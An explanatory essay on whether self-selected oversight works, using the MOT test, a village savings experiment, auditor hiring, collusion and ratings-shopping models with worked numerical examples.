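# Choosing Your Own Monitor: Whether Self-Selected Oversight Works

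## What does it mean to choose your own monitor, and when is monitoring effective?

A monitor is a person or body that observes someone's conduct and reports on it to a party who cannot see that conduct directly. Financial auditors do this for shareholders, and environmental auditors do it for pollution regulators. The monitored party often chooses the monitor. Companies engage their auditors, factories hire the consultants who measure their emissions, and developers of advanced AI systems invite outside evaluators to test their models. The worry is that people will pick someone who goes easy on them. There are also reasons to expect the opposite, and economists have run field experiments in villages and among factories that bear on which is right.

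Economists describe these arrangements with three roles. The *principal* is the party on whose behalf the monitoring happens, such as a regulator, an investor or the public. The *agent* is the party whose conduct is in question. The *monitor* watches the agent and reports to the principal. A monitor is useful because of a problem called hidden action. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) presents the standard version of this problem, which comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. The principal gives the agent a task and sees the result, but does not see how hard the agent worked, because watching is impractical or impossible. Luck also affects the result, and because the principal does not know exactly how much, they cannot infer the agent's effort from the result.

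### An everyday case

Most British cars over three years old need a yearly roadworthiness test, the MOT. The principal is the state, acting for everyone else on the road. The agent is the car's owner, who has to keep the brakes and tyres in order and would often rather not pay for it. Crashes are poor evidence of upkeep, since a neglected car can run for years without one and a well-kept car can still crash. So a tester at a garage inspects the car and passes or fails it.

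Car owners pick the garage that carries out their MOT test. Under the government's guidance, *Getting an MOT*, they can use any approved test centre, and the Institute of the Motor Industry put the number of centres at around 23,000 in *What can we learn from the What Car? MOT investigation?* The tester is therefore a *chosen monitor*, meaning one whom the agent (here, the owner) picks, either freely or from an approved list. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which approves the testers and polices the scheme, could in principle draw a garage by lot for each car or send its own examiner. The tester would then be an *assigned monitor*, meaning one picked by lottery or by someone other than the agent.

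### Four powers

"Choosing your monitor" can cover four powers: picking the monitor, paying it, deciding what it may see and must examine, and dismissing it or declining to renew it. People confuse these powers because one party holds all four in ordinary private hiring.

In the MOT, the car's owner and the state share control over the monitor. The owner picks the garage and pays it, but the state caps the fee, at £54.85 for a car according to *Getting an MOT*, so a garage cannot openly charge extra for leniency. Government standards fix what the tester examines, so an owner cannot order a test that leaves out the brakes. The owner can take the car elsewhere next year, but only DVSA can bar a garage from testing altogether. It bars about 300 garages a year, based on figures in its *How we're tackling MOT fraud*.

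*Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment* (Breza and Chandrasekhar, 2019) describes a savings experiment in 60 villages in Karnataka, India, in which some savers could choose their monitor but controlled almost nothing else. The researchers helped villagers set a six-month savings goal and gave some of them a monitor, another villager who received bi-weekly information about the saver's account balance. The saver is the agent, and the principal is, loosely, the village, whose members care whether a neighbour is responsible with money but cannot see the account. In 30 villages the researchers paired savers and monitors at random. In the other 30 the savers took turns, in random order, choosing from a pool of monitors the researchers had drawn up. No saver decided what the monitor would learn, and each pairing lasted for the whole experiment, so a saver who regretted the choice could not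 switch.

A factory that hires its own auditor has far more power than just the choice of auditor, so evidence about choice alone may not apply well to it. An agent with no say over who the monitor is can still cripple the monitoring by restricting access. If DVSA assigned an MOT tester but the owner could forbid the tester to lift the car off the ground, the tester would find very few corroded brake pipes.

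Economists use the term "endogenous monitoring" for two separate questions. "Endogenous" only means that someone inside the model makes the choice, instead of the theorist fixing it in advance. Breza and Chandrasekhar apply the word to the villages where savers chose their own monitors. In another line of work, the principal chooses how closely to look. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, start from a call-centre manager who can sort recorded calls into a few coarse ratings or many fine ones, pays more for the finer sorting, and ties wages to the ratings. Dittrich and Kocher (2014), in *Monitoring and Pay*, had people in a laboratory set both the intensity of monitoring and the wage. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the principal picks an intensity between 0 and 1 at every moment, which is the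 probability of catching an infraction, and pays a cost proportional to it. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) adds a choice of where to look, against an agent who can reshape the evidence.

These results concern how much monitoring is worthwhile when the principal chooses the monitor. She wants the truth, or as much of it as her resources allow. An agent choosing its own monitor may want something else entirely, so the results do not answer the question here.

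### What counts as effective

Monitoring is effective if it changes the agent's conduct in the direction the principal wants, or if it gives the principal accurate information about that conduct. It can do one without the other. A savings monitor is there to get someone to save, and it hardly matters whether the village gets precise figures. The MOT is meant both to push owners to make repairs and to let the state keep dangerous cars off the road when they haven't.

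Accounting researchers tend to judge a monitor first by the information it provides. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) define a good audit by its accuracy, meaning whether the accounts present the company's condition fairly. They then ran a policy-capturing study, which infers what people value from their judgements of cases that differ in several respects at once. The participants sat on audit committees, the board committees that deal with a company's auditor. They valued accuracy most, with the quality of the auditor's communications close behind. This is mildly encouraging, since committee members represent the client, though they have less at stake in a study than when their own company's accounts are audited.

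An older definition splits accuracy into two parts, which is more useful for comparing monitors. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo proposed that audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, as Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng recount in *Measuring Audit Quality*. This is the product of detection and candour. *Detection* is the probability that a monitor finds a violation that exists, and *candour* is the probability that it reports a violation it has found. *Capture* is a failure of candour that happens because the monitor has come to serve the agent's interest instead of the principal's. *Monitor shopping* is an agent's search for a captured monitor, or for whichever monitor will write the most favourable report.

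A clean report may mean that the agent complied, that the agent broke the rule and the monitor missed it, or that the monitor saw the violation and kept quiet. The report looks the same in all three cases. DVSA's *MOT fraudsters handed suspended sentences for untested vehicles* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a tester in Bristol issued pass certificates for 223 vehicles he had never tested, and a mechanic paid him £11,428 for the service. Investigators discovered the fraud when they saw a certificate issued in under a minute with no car at the garage. DVSA calls passes for untested vehicles "ghost" MOTs and estimates that they make up nearly 80% of fraudulent MOTs.

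A pass can be weak evidence that a car is roadworthy. Suppose a fifth of the cars in a district are unroadworthy, and testers never fail a sound car. If testers find and report the faults in 30% of the bad cars, about 15% of the cars that pass are bad. If they do so for only 16% of the bad cars, the figure is about 17%. If ghost testers pass every car, it stays at 20%, and the principal has learned nothing. A clean report can therefore be real evidence, but its strength increases with the chance that the tester finds a fault multiplied by the chance that the tester reports it, and the report shows neither.

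Estimating them takes a *back-check*, an independent second measurement of the same thing. DVSA does this every year by re-testing a random sample of cars at the garages that have just tested them. What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars* gives the results for 2023–24. DVSA's examiners disagreed with the garage on 13.7% of 1,487 cars; 10.7% had passed but should have failed, and 3.0% had failed but should have passed. These must be shares of the whole sample, because they add up to 13.7%, although the magazine presents the 10.7% as a share of the cars that passed. The error rate among passes alone would be somewhat higher. However, the examiners judged 123 of the roughly 200 disagreements too marginal to act on, so the "2.9 million" in the headline probably overstates the danger on the roads.

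Even this back-check, which is a good one, measures only whether the test result was correct. The data show the same disagreement whether the tester missed a worn tyre or noticed it and passed the car anyway. Other checks reveal less. DVSA concedes in *Improving MOT site reviews* that its full inspections of garages "don't always tell us if vehicles tested are receiving the correct result". Testers must now photograph every car, as Jervis reported in *Say cheese! MoT testers must now take a picture of every car* (2026). This makes ghost testing harder, but a photo proves only that the car was there.

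### The deterrence condition

The conduct half of the definition has a simple piece of theory behind it. Take an agent who would gain $g$ by violating a rule. The monitor finds the violation with probability $d$ (detection) and reports what it finds with probability $c$ (candour), and a report brings a penalty $F$. On average, violating is then worth $g - dcF$ to the agent, and complying is worth zero. The agent complies if

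$$d \times c \times F \ge g.$$

In words: detection times candour times the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from violating.

This condition assumes that the agent cares only about averages, that every report leads to the penalty, and that an agent who complies is never reported. If a complying agent has a probability $f$ of being falsely reported, the condition becomes $(dc - f) \times F \ge g$, which is harder to meet because complying no longer removes all risk of the penalty. Strictly speaking, $d$ and $c$ should also be the agent's beliefs about the monitor, since even an excellent monitor won't deter an agent who thinks it is incompetent.

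Suppose a regulator can assign an outsider to inspect a plant or let the firm choose an insider. The outsider reports everything it finds (candour 1) but doesn't know the plant, so it finds only 30% of violations. The insider knows where to look and finds 80%. The insider deters more than the outsider if its candour is above 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. At exactly 0.375, the insider stays quiet about five of every eight violations it finds and still matches the outsider.

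With a penalty of 100 and a gain from violating of 20, the two sides of that threshold look like this:

| Monitor | Detection | Candour | Expected penalty | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned outsider | 0.3 | 1 | 30 | complies |
| Chosen insider, low candour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | violates |
| Chosen insider, higher candour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | complies |

An insider with a candour of 0.3 deters less than the outsider but still enough to stop this agent. The agent's gain is 20, so a candour of 0.25 would be enough (0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 20). The difference between the two monitors would matter for agents with more to gain, because the outsider stops anyone whose gain is 30 or less, while this insider stops only those whose gain is 24 or less.

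The table also shows a further problem with relying on clean reports. Under the outsider and the more candid insider, the agent complies and every report is clean. Under the low-candour insider, the agent violates, yet the report is still clean 84% of the time. Only this last monitor ever reports a violation, so a regulator who judged monitors by how many violations they reported would choose the one that fails to prevent them.

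A chosen monitor need not be an insider, and an assigned one need not be scrupulous. The example assumes both because choosing a monitor is worth considering when it offers better detection at some risk to candour. The size of that risk depends partly on the penalty, which the condition treats as a separate number. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who rely on an auditor to check a manager, and point out that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. In the example, once the insider has found the violation, a firm facing a penalty of 100 would pay up to 100 for silence. If the penalty doubled, it would pay up to 200. If that lowered the insider's candour from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected penalty would fall from 40 to 32, and the tougher rule would deter less.

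The penalty can also depend on who the monitor is. Savers in the villages paid no fine for missing a goal, but they could lose standing. In Breza and Chandrasekhar's model, a saver loses more standing when the monitor is well connected, because news of a missed goal travels further. A villager who picks the best-connected person in the pool therefore effectively raises her own penalty.

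## Why would anyone choose a strict monitor?

A villager who picks a well-connected savings monitor is choosing a strict monitor over more lenient ones. Economists have offered three reasons why an agent might do this. The agent may get better terms from people who know that someone is watching. The agent may know which monitor suits the job when the principal doesn't. Or the agent may have little to hide and choose a strict monitor to prove it.

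### Selling part of a company

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers a hypothetical man who owns and runs a company and then sells part of it. While he owns all of it, he pays in full for every perk he takes, such as a grander office or a job for a friend. After he sells half, each pound of perks costs him only 50p because the new shareholders bear the rest, so he takes more. The buyers expect this and pay less for their shares.

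The seller ends up paying for all the perks that buyers expect, including the half that seems to fall on them. Let $V'$ be the value of the company once buyers have allowed for his perks, and let $\alpha$ be the share he keeps. Buyers pay him $(1-\alpha)V'$, and his remaining shares are worth $\alpha V'$, so his total wealth is

$$(1-\alpha)V' + \alpha V' = V'.$$

If the company would have been worth $V^*$ with him as sole owner, he bears the entire drop in value, $V^* - V'$.

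This gives him a reason to hire someone to restrain him. Suppose the company would be worth £1 million with no perks, and that after selling half he would take £200,000 of them. The buyers pay £400,000 and he keeps shares worth £400,000, so he has £800,000. Now suppose he can sign a contract for audits that cost £30,000 in total and limit his perks to £50,000. The company is then worth £920,000, and his cash and shares together are worth the same amount. He has £120,000 more in cash and shares but £150,000 less in perks. He would take those extra perks only because other people help pay for them, so they are worth less to him than they cost. If he values them at 60p in the pound, he loses £90,000 of enjoyment and comes out £30,000 ahead. If he valued them at more than 80p, he would refuse the audits.

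Jensen and Meckling call this kind of spending *bonding costs*. An agent incurs them to guarantee that he won't harm the principal, or that the principal will be compensated if he does. One of their examples is a contractual promise to have a public accountant audit the books. In their model it makes no difference whether the owner or the shareholders pay the auditor, since the owner bears the cost either way through the share price. *Auditing the Auditors* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) summarises the parallel argument about debt. Managers who have borrowed money can gamble with it, keep the winnings and default on the losses, so lenders charge more. A borrower that accepts limits on risk and hires an auditor to confirm its compliance may get a lower rate.

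The owner in this model wants only limited scrutiny. Jensen and Meckling note that the contract has to state clearly how far the shareholders may go, because shareholders with open-ended rights might tighten their control until the owner was worse off than with no monitoring at all. He would therefore choose a monitor just strict enough to reassure buyers.

The model also assumes that the auditor is honest. Shareholders' spending on monitoring reduces the owner's perks, though each extra pound reduces them by less. The auditor has no interests of its own, and nobody can bribe it. Buyers correctly estimate, on average, how much it will restrain the owner. The argument therefore explains why an agent would want to buy strict monitoring, but not whether a hired auditor would supply it.

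### Audits before the law required them

If Jensen and Meckling are right, companies should have bought audits before any law required them. Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for such audits in history, starting with the merchant guilds of medieval England. Guild officers managed the members' property, and a committee of members typically audited their accounts, as Gunther and Moore recount. An auditor who covered for the officers risked losing his reputation, property or membership. A committee was also harder to win over than a single auditor. Joint-stock companies, which raised money for trading voyages from the sixteenth century, similarly used committees of shareholders or directors.

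The guilds are good evidence that people will arrange monitoring for themselves, but weaker evidence about agents who choose their own monitor, because the auditors were guild members checking on their own money.

American companies of the early twentieth century come closer to choosing a strict monitor, since many hired outside accountants before federal regulators required it. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, used software to search the old annual reports of 1,528 public companies for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of the companies had an audit in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring audits in 1934, which raised the share by an estimated 8 percentage points at most.

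Not all of the 80% was voluntary. The New York Stock Exchange, which listed 56% of the companies in the sample, had been asking listing companies to commit to annual audits since April 1932. But this can't explain much of the rise, because 82% of companies traded on that exchange already had professional auditors in 1926, according to an earlier count cited in *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021).

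Bourveau and colleagues also found that companies tended to hire auditors with many clients and no dominant one, which the researchers treat as a sign of independence. Companies also favoured auditors who specialised in their industry and had offices near their headquarters, which the researchers take as signs of competence. These preferences were, if anything, stronger before the SEC existed than after. Nearness is the most doubtful of these signs, because a nearby auditor may have close ties to the directors rather than a good knowledge of the business.

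The companies that never bought an audit fit the bonding argument fairly well. They were larger and more profitable than the rest, their shares traded less easily, and they were more likely to pay dividends. A rich company whose shareholders hold on to their shares and collect dividends has less need to reassure potential investors.

British evidence supports the argument less well. Shareholders formally appointed the auditors of nineteenth-century railways, but a witness told a parliamentary committee in 1849 that the directors generally had "the selection of their own auditors" because they could sway the vote. Edwards and West found 69 companies, 22 of them railways, that paid professional accountants for a "continuous audit", with checks running through the year. It could cost £300 at a time when the average annual wage was under £50. Directors presented it as a protection for shareholders,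 but Edwards and West argue that it mainly helped the directors catch careless or dishonest employees. If so, the directors were acting as principals, with their clerks as agents, and the audit did little to bond the directors themselves. A count of voluntary audits includes both those that bond directors and those that help them monitor their staff.

Mills (1990), in *Agency, Auditing and the Unregulated Environment*, argues that economists have understated how far the law intervened in early audits. She considers the pre-modern record too thin to show that audits would exist if the law only enforced contracts. The American figures are better evidence, but they show only that companies bought audits and preferred auditors with respectable traits, not how often those auditors reported what they found.

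### Letting the better-informed party choose

The principal often doesn't know what good monitoring looks like, although so far we have assumed that she does and asked whether the agent would accept it. A plant manager, for example, may be the only person who knows where a leak would show up. Demski, Patell and Wolfson (1984), in *Decentralized Choice of Monitoring Systems*, model a principal who can use one of several monitoring systems and an agent who knows more than she does about how the firm produces its goods. They find that she may do better by letting the agent pick the system, even though his pay will depend on what it shows.

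This simple example is not taken from their paper. A plant is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the manager knows which. The principal can install only one of two meters. The meter that fits the plant gives a good reading 90% of the time if the manager works hard and 10% if he slacks. The other meter gives a good reading half the time whatever he does. Hard work costs the manager 20 and is worth 120 to the principal. She can pay him a bonus for a good reading but can't fine him for a bad one.

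If she picks the meter herself, it fits half the time. A bonus of 25 makes the manager work when the meter fits, because working raises his chance of the bonus by 80 percentage points, which is worth 20 to him. When it doesn't fit, he slacks. On average she gets work worth 60 and pays 17.5 in bonuses, which leaves her 42.5.

If the manager picks, he can choose the useless meter, slack, and collect the bonus half the time. To stop this, she has to raise the bonus to 50. Slacking under the useless meter then brings him 25 on average. Choosing the right meter and working brings him 0.9 × 50 − 20, which is also 25, so he has no reason to cheat. (A slightly larger bonus would make him strictly prefer to work.) She now pays 45 on average, but she gets work worth 120 every time and keeps 75. The higher bonus lets her use what the manager knows, but if his work is worth less than 55, she would do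 better to pick a meter blind.

For this to work, the principal must know how each meter behaves in each type of plant, even though she doesn't know which type she has. She uses that knowledge to set the bonus. She must also control which meters the manager can choose from. Otherwise, a salesman could offer him a third meter that gives a good reading 90% of the time even when he slacks. With a bonus of 50, the manager would choose it, stop working and collect 45 on average.

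Demski and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why companies can choose among alternative accounting methods. An accounting method can be badly suited to a business, but only a person measuring the business can have an interest in keeping it as a client. Their argument therefore supports letting a firm choose the method of measurement more than letting it choose the person who measures.

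### Strictness as a signal

A strict monitor can be useful even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Suppose there are two types of agent that outsiders, such as customers or investors, can't tell apart. Careful agents violate a rule with probability 0.1 and careless ones with probability 0.6. A strict monitor detects 90% of violations and a lax one 20%, and both report everything they detect. A reported violation costs the agent 100. Outsiders pay a premium $V$ to an agent with a pass from the strict monitor, and nothing extra for a pass from the lax one.

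| Agent | Monitor | Chance of a reported violation | Chance of a pass | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Strict | 0.09 | 0.91 | $0.91V - 9$ |
| Careful | Lax | 0.02 | 0.98 | $-2$ |
| Careless | Strict | 0.54 | 0.46 | $0.46V - 54$ |
| Careless | Lax | 0.12 | 0.88 | $-12$ |

A careful agent prefers the strict monitor if $0.91V - 9 > -2$, which means a premium $V$ above about 7.7. A careless agent prefers it only if $0.46V - 54 > -12$, which means a premium above about 91.3. When the premium is between those two figures, careful agents choose the strict monitor and careless ones choose the lax monitor. The choice is then a *signal*, an action that reveals what sort of agent someone is because only one sort finds it worthwhile. The savings experiment involved a related idea, with standing in the village in place of the premium.

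Outsiders can learn a lot about an agent from which monitor certified it. About 1% of agents who pass with the strict monitor have committed an undetected violation (0.01 / 0.91), compared with about 55% of those who pass with the lax one (0.48 / 0.88).

The monitor's name helps only if outsiders know how strict that monitor is, though. If they can't tell strict from lax, and every pass earns $V$, a careful agent gets $0.91V - 9$ from the strict monitor and $0.98V - 2$ from the lax one. A careless agent gets $0.46V - 54$ from the strict monitor and $0.88V - 12$ from the lax one. Both therefore choose the lax monitor, whatever the premium is, and if the two types are equally common, about 30% of the agents who pass have an undetected violation. Raising the premium makes things worse, since it increases the reward for picking the monitor more likely to give a pass. The MOT comes close to this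 case, because a pass from any approved garage satisfies the law.

Careful agents may choose a strict monitor even if only some outsiders can tell a strict pass from a lax one. Suppose the premium is 50, and a share $q$ of the outsiders' money comes from people who pay it only for a strict pass, while the rest pay for any pass. A careful agent gets 36.5 from the strict monitor and $49(1-q) - 2$ from the lax one, so he picks the strict monitor as long as $q$ is above about 21%. Careless agents still pick the lax one. A fairly small group of informed outsiders could therefore support a market in strict monitoring, provided that agents want their business.

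Whether real audiences have this knowledge is disputed. Bourveau and colleagues discuss the objection that an audit is a *credence good*, one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after buying it. They reply that companies evidently did distinguish between auditors before the SEC existed, perhaps by reputation. Gunther and Moore describe a 1993 study by Teoh and Wong in which share prices responded more to earnings announcements when a major accounting firm had done the audit, which suggests that investors trusted the big firms more. But a firm's size is only a rough guide to its strictness, and the signal in the example depends on knowing how strict each monitor is.

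### After the shares are sold

The owner who sold half his company gained £30,000 by signing up for audits. Once he has the buyers' £460,000, he can gain again by dropping the audits. If he goes back to taking £200,000 of perks, the company's value falls to £800,000 and his half falls from £460,000 to £400,000. He loses £60,000 on his shares, but the extra perks are worth £90,000 to him, so he gains another £30,000 while the buyers lose £60,000.

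Buyers who expect this will pay only £400,000 unless something stops him from dropping or weakening the audit. The bond is therefore worth something only if he gives up the power to dismiss the auditor and to restrict what it examines. A company that hopes to sell more shares later has some reason to keep its auditor anyway, unlike an owner who has all the money he needs.

Bad news can change an agent's interest in the same way. In *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing* (Pagano and Immordino, 2008), managers know more than shareholders about the company's prospects, and they enjoy running a large business. When closing the company would be best for shareholders, managers may misreport its condition and even bribe the auditor. Managers therefore least want an honest audit when shareholders most need one. In the model, shareholders choose the quality of the audit, which at least keeps that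 decision away from managers who have something to hide.

The careful agent in the signalling example faces the same temptation. With a premium of 50, he expects 36.5 from the strict monitor and −2 from the lax one, so he signs up with the strict monitor at the start of the year. Then he breaks the rule by accident and knows it. The strict monitor will probably catch him, so his expected payoff from staying is now 0.1 × 50 − 90, or −85. With the lax monitor it would be −20. If he can still switch, he will want to, even though he was sincere when he signed up.

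Outsiders can discourage an agent from switching monitors if they notice the switch and draw the right conclusion. Switching would improve the agent's position by 65, so he will stay if the resulting loss of trust would hurt him by more than that. Gunther and Moore report a study by Hackenbrack and Hogan (2002) which suggests that investors pay attention to such changes. Share prices responded less to earnings announcements after a company changed auditors in circumstances that hinted at a conflict, and more after it changed to get more service and monitoring. But outsiders can't always tell why a company changed its auditor, and an agent with something to hide has good reason to offer an innocent explanation.

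A simpler protection is to make the agent choose early and then hold it to the choice, as the savings experiment did.

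## Why might choice favour lenient monitors?

An agent who must keep the monitor he chose can still pay that monitor to keep quiet. Tirole (1985) modelled such deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, a principal employs an agent and a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that the agent's job was easier than he claims. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it. Tirole argues that these side deals can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal.

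### Paying for silence

Suppose a road contractor gets an extra 100 if the ground is rocky. The ground is soft, and an inspector has a core sample that proves it. If the inspector earns the same whatever he reports, the contractor can give him 50 to hide the sample, and each ends up 50 better off.

The principal can prevent this by paying the inspector a reward $R$ for producing the sample. The contractor would pay at most what he stands to lose, $B$, so no bribe can tempt the inspector if

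$$R \ge B.$$

Here that means a reward of 100. A smaller reward may be enough, because a bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the contractor. The contractor might have to disguise the money as a job for the inspector's cousin, and both men risk prosecution. If each pound the contractor spends is worth only 60p to the inspector, a reward of 60 is enough.

With a reward of 100, the principal hands the inspector everything she saves on the contractor. She can recover some of it by paying a lower salary, because the inspector will expect to earn a reward now and then. But most people dislike uncertain income and would want compensation for it. Rewards also tempt monitors to make false accusations if the evidence is easy to forge. This risk is fairly low with a core sample and much higher with an auditor's opinion that a company has overvalued its stock.

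The contractor could also pay the inspector not to drill at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe if inspecting is cheap and likely to turn something up.

The road example illustrates why. Suppose drilling costs the inspector 4 and has an 80% chance of proving that soft ground is soft. A contractor who knows the ground is soft would pay up to 80 to prevent the drilling. With a reward of 100, the inspector expects 0.8 × 100 − 4 = 76 from drilling, so both are better off if the contractor pays the inspector 78 not to drill. Raising the reward to 105 removes the temptation, because the inspector then expects 80 from drilling. If drilling cost 20 and worked only 10% of the time, the contractor would pay at most 10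 to prevent it, but the reward would have to be 300.

Letting the contractor pick the inspector makes collusion easier. If one inspector in ten would take a bribe, a contractor assigned an inspector at random has a 10% chance of getting a corruptible one. If he can choose among ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one is corruptible, and he only has to work out which. He may not even need a bribe if he pays the inspector's fee and decides whether to hire him again.

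### The value of keeping a client

Monitors hired by the people they monitor rarely get a reward for reporting a violation and are more likely to lose a client. DeAngelo (1981), who defined audit quality as both finding problems and reporting them honestly, explained why an auditor might badly want to keep a client even in a competitive market. *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her argument and criticises it.

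She assumes that an auditor's first year with a client is the most expensive, because the auditor has to learn the business. Suppose the first audit costs 160 and each later one costs 50. Auditors who compete for the client will cut their bids until they only break even over the whole relationship. At a discount rate of 10%, the break-even fee is 60 a year. The winner loses 100 in the first year and then makes 10 a year, and those later profits are worth 10 / 0.1 = 100 today. Accountants call the cheap first bid *low-balling*.

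After the first year, the auditor has a client worth 100. A rival can't take the client by undercutting, since it would have to pay to learn about the client. But the client can threaten to leave for other reasons, and the auditor would lose the 100 if it left.

Now suppose the auditor finds a violation. If it reports the violation, the client leaves. If it stays silent, it keeps the client, but there is a 20% chance that someone exposes its silence, which would cost it 300 in total, including the loss of this client. On average, silence is worth

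$$100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 40,$$

so silence pays. It stops paying when the probability of exposure rises above one third, because 300 / 3 = 100.

The result depends on how likely the auditor thinks it is that reporting will drive the client away. If a client would leave only half the time, perhaps because it fears how investors would interpret the switch, the auditor protects only 50 on average by staying silent, and a one-in-six chance of exposure would be enough to deter it from doing so.

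Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. This weakens DeAngelo's explanation of where the profit comes from, but the source of the profit doesn't seem to affect a monitor's decision about whether to stay silent. A monitor with a comfortable fee and no learning costs has just as much to lose by speaking up.

Competition for clients could also make monitors more careful. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* measured competition by how often rival auditors looked up a company's regulatory filings, and linked more competition to better audits by the existing auditor. An auditor may lose a client to a rival for doing sloppy work as well as for being too strict.

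### When reputation and liability are enough

DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that an auditor's other clients could keep it honest. An auditor that keeps quiet for one client risks losing the rest if the truth comes out. Large audit firms have more clients to lose, so she argued that they should provide better audits than small ones.

The cost of 300 in the example could come from four other clients, each worth 100, half of whom would leave after a scandal. The auditor would lose 200 from them and 100 from the client it had protected. With different numbers of other clients, the calculation changes as follows:

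| Other clients | Cost of exposure | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% |
| 4 | 300 | 33% |
| 20 | 1,100 | 9% |

An auditor with only one client has nothing to lose by staying silent, because it would certainly lose that client by reporting. If it has twenty other clients, even a 10% chance of exposure is enough to make it report. Concern for its reputation therefore gives a monitor reason to report when exposure is fairly likely and it has plenty of other business to lose.

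Exposure also has to come soon. If the truth takes ten years to emerge, a loss of 300 is worth only about 116 today at a 10% discount rate. The auditor with four other clients would then stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 86%. A bank that hides its losses may collapse within a few years and lead investigators to its auditor. If a factory releases slightly too much smoke, probably nobody will trace the harm to the consultant who measured the emissions.

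A monitor's other clients must also want an honest monitor, or at least want other people to think they have one. Drivers who want an easy MOT would not leave a garage because they heard it had passed a car with bad brakes, and the news might even bring in business.

Size can be misleading too, because the partners in a large firm don't all have the same incentives. The partner in charge of a big client may lose a bonus if the client leaves, while all the partners share the losses from a scandal. Arthur Andersen had many other clients to lose when it approved Enron's accounts, and it collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out.

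If reputation is valuable, clients should pay more for an auditor with a good one. Simunic and Stein found mixed evidence for this in 1986. A study of 397 American audits found that the eight largest firms charged about the same as smaller ones, or slightly less, while a study of 136 Australian companies found that the large firms charged significantly more. Later Australian work found most of the premium among very small companies. Simunic and Stein point out that fees reflect the amount of work as well as its price, and that large firms may have lower costs, either of which could hide a premium. They describe another study, of 51 listed companies that switched between large and small auditors, in which share prices moved in the predicted direction, but by too little to rule out chance.

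Legal liability can deter an auditor that has no other clients to lose. With a 20% chance of exposure, the auditor with no other business would no longer keep quiet if it also faced damages of 400, because its expected loss would be 0.2 × (100 + 400) = 100. But a small auditor may not have 400. If paying 150 would bankrupt it, damages above that amount add no further deterrence. Insurance could cover larger damages, but then the insurer would pay them.

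Heavier liability has drawbacks even if it works. Deng and Shibano, in *Auditors' Liability, Investments, and Capital Markets*, model a company that knows more about its prospects than potential investors do. In their model, raising the auditor's liability reduces audit failures and makes capital cheaper for new projects, but it also reduces the number of profitable new investments.

### Picking the best of several honest reports

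Neither liability nor reputation helps much if the monitors have done nothing wrong. Suppose a hotel needs a fire-safety score of at least 70 but deserves a 60. Its inspectors are honest and right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The hotel can order several inspections and publish only the best score.

| Inspections | Average of the best score | Chance of at least one pass |
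|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 58% |

The hotel deserves a score one standard deviation below the pass mark, so a single inspector passes it 16% of the time. The chance that all five inspectors fail it is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one passes it is 58%. For any test with errors of this kind, the best of two results overstates the truth by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of three by about 0.85, and the best of five by about 1.16.

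These figures assume that the inspectors' errors are independent. If the inspectors all use the same faulty instrument, their scores are less likely to differ, so choosing the highest one inflates the result less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the highest of five scores is about 8 points too high instead of 12.

A principal who saw all of the same five inspections would find them very useful. Their average score has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a hotel that deserves a 60 would have only a 1% chance of averaging 70 or more. The scores become misleading when the hotel decides which ones to show. A guest who knew there had been five inspections could at least subtract 12 points from the best score, but usually only the hotel knows how many it ordered.

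This can also confuse a regulator who uses back-checks. If she re-inspects only hotels that published a pass, she will find that their scores are too high, and she may accuse honest inspectors of corruption. To distinguish selective publication from corruption, she would need to check a sample of all inspections, including those the hotels threw away.

Skreta and Veldkamp used the same idea in 2009 to explain inflated credit ratings, which are meant to tell investors how risky a bond or other debt is. The company that issues the debt pays for its rating, and this had been the practice since the 1970s. For most of that time, though, agencies raised ratings more often than they cut them, so the payments alone don't explain why inflation appeared when it did. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that it appeared because assets became more complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer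 gains little by asking several of them. They disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages, so the highest rating is further from the truth.

In the hotel example, greater complexity would mean larger errors. If the standard deviation of the inspectors' errors were only 2 points, the best of five scores would be about 2 points too high, and the hotel would almost never get a pass. Shopping misleads investors only if they fail to allow for it, so Skreta and Veldkamp's argument works best for those who take the published rating at face value.

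Real rating agencies may also inflate their ratings to win business. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models both this and ratings shopping. In the model, an agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the investment fails. The issuer pays only for ratings it decides to use, and some investors trust whatever rating they see.

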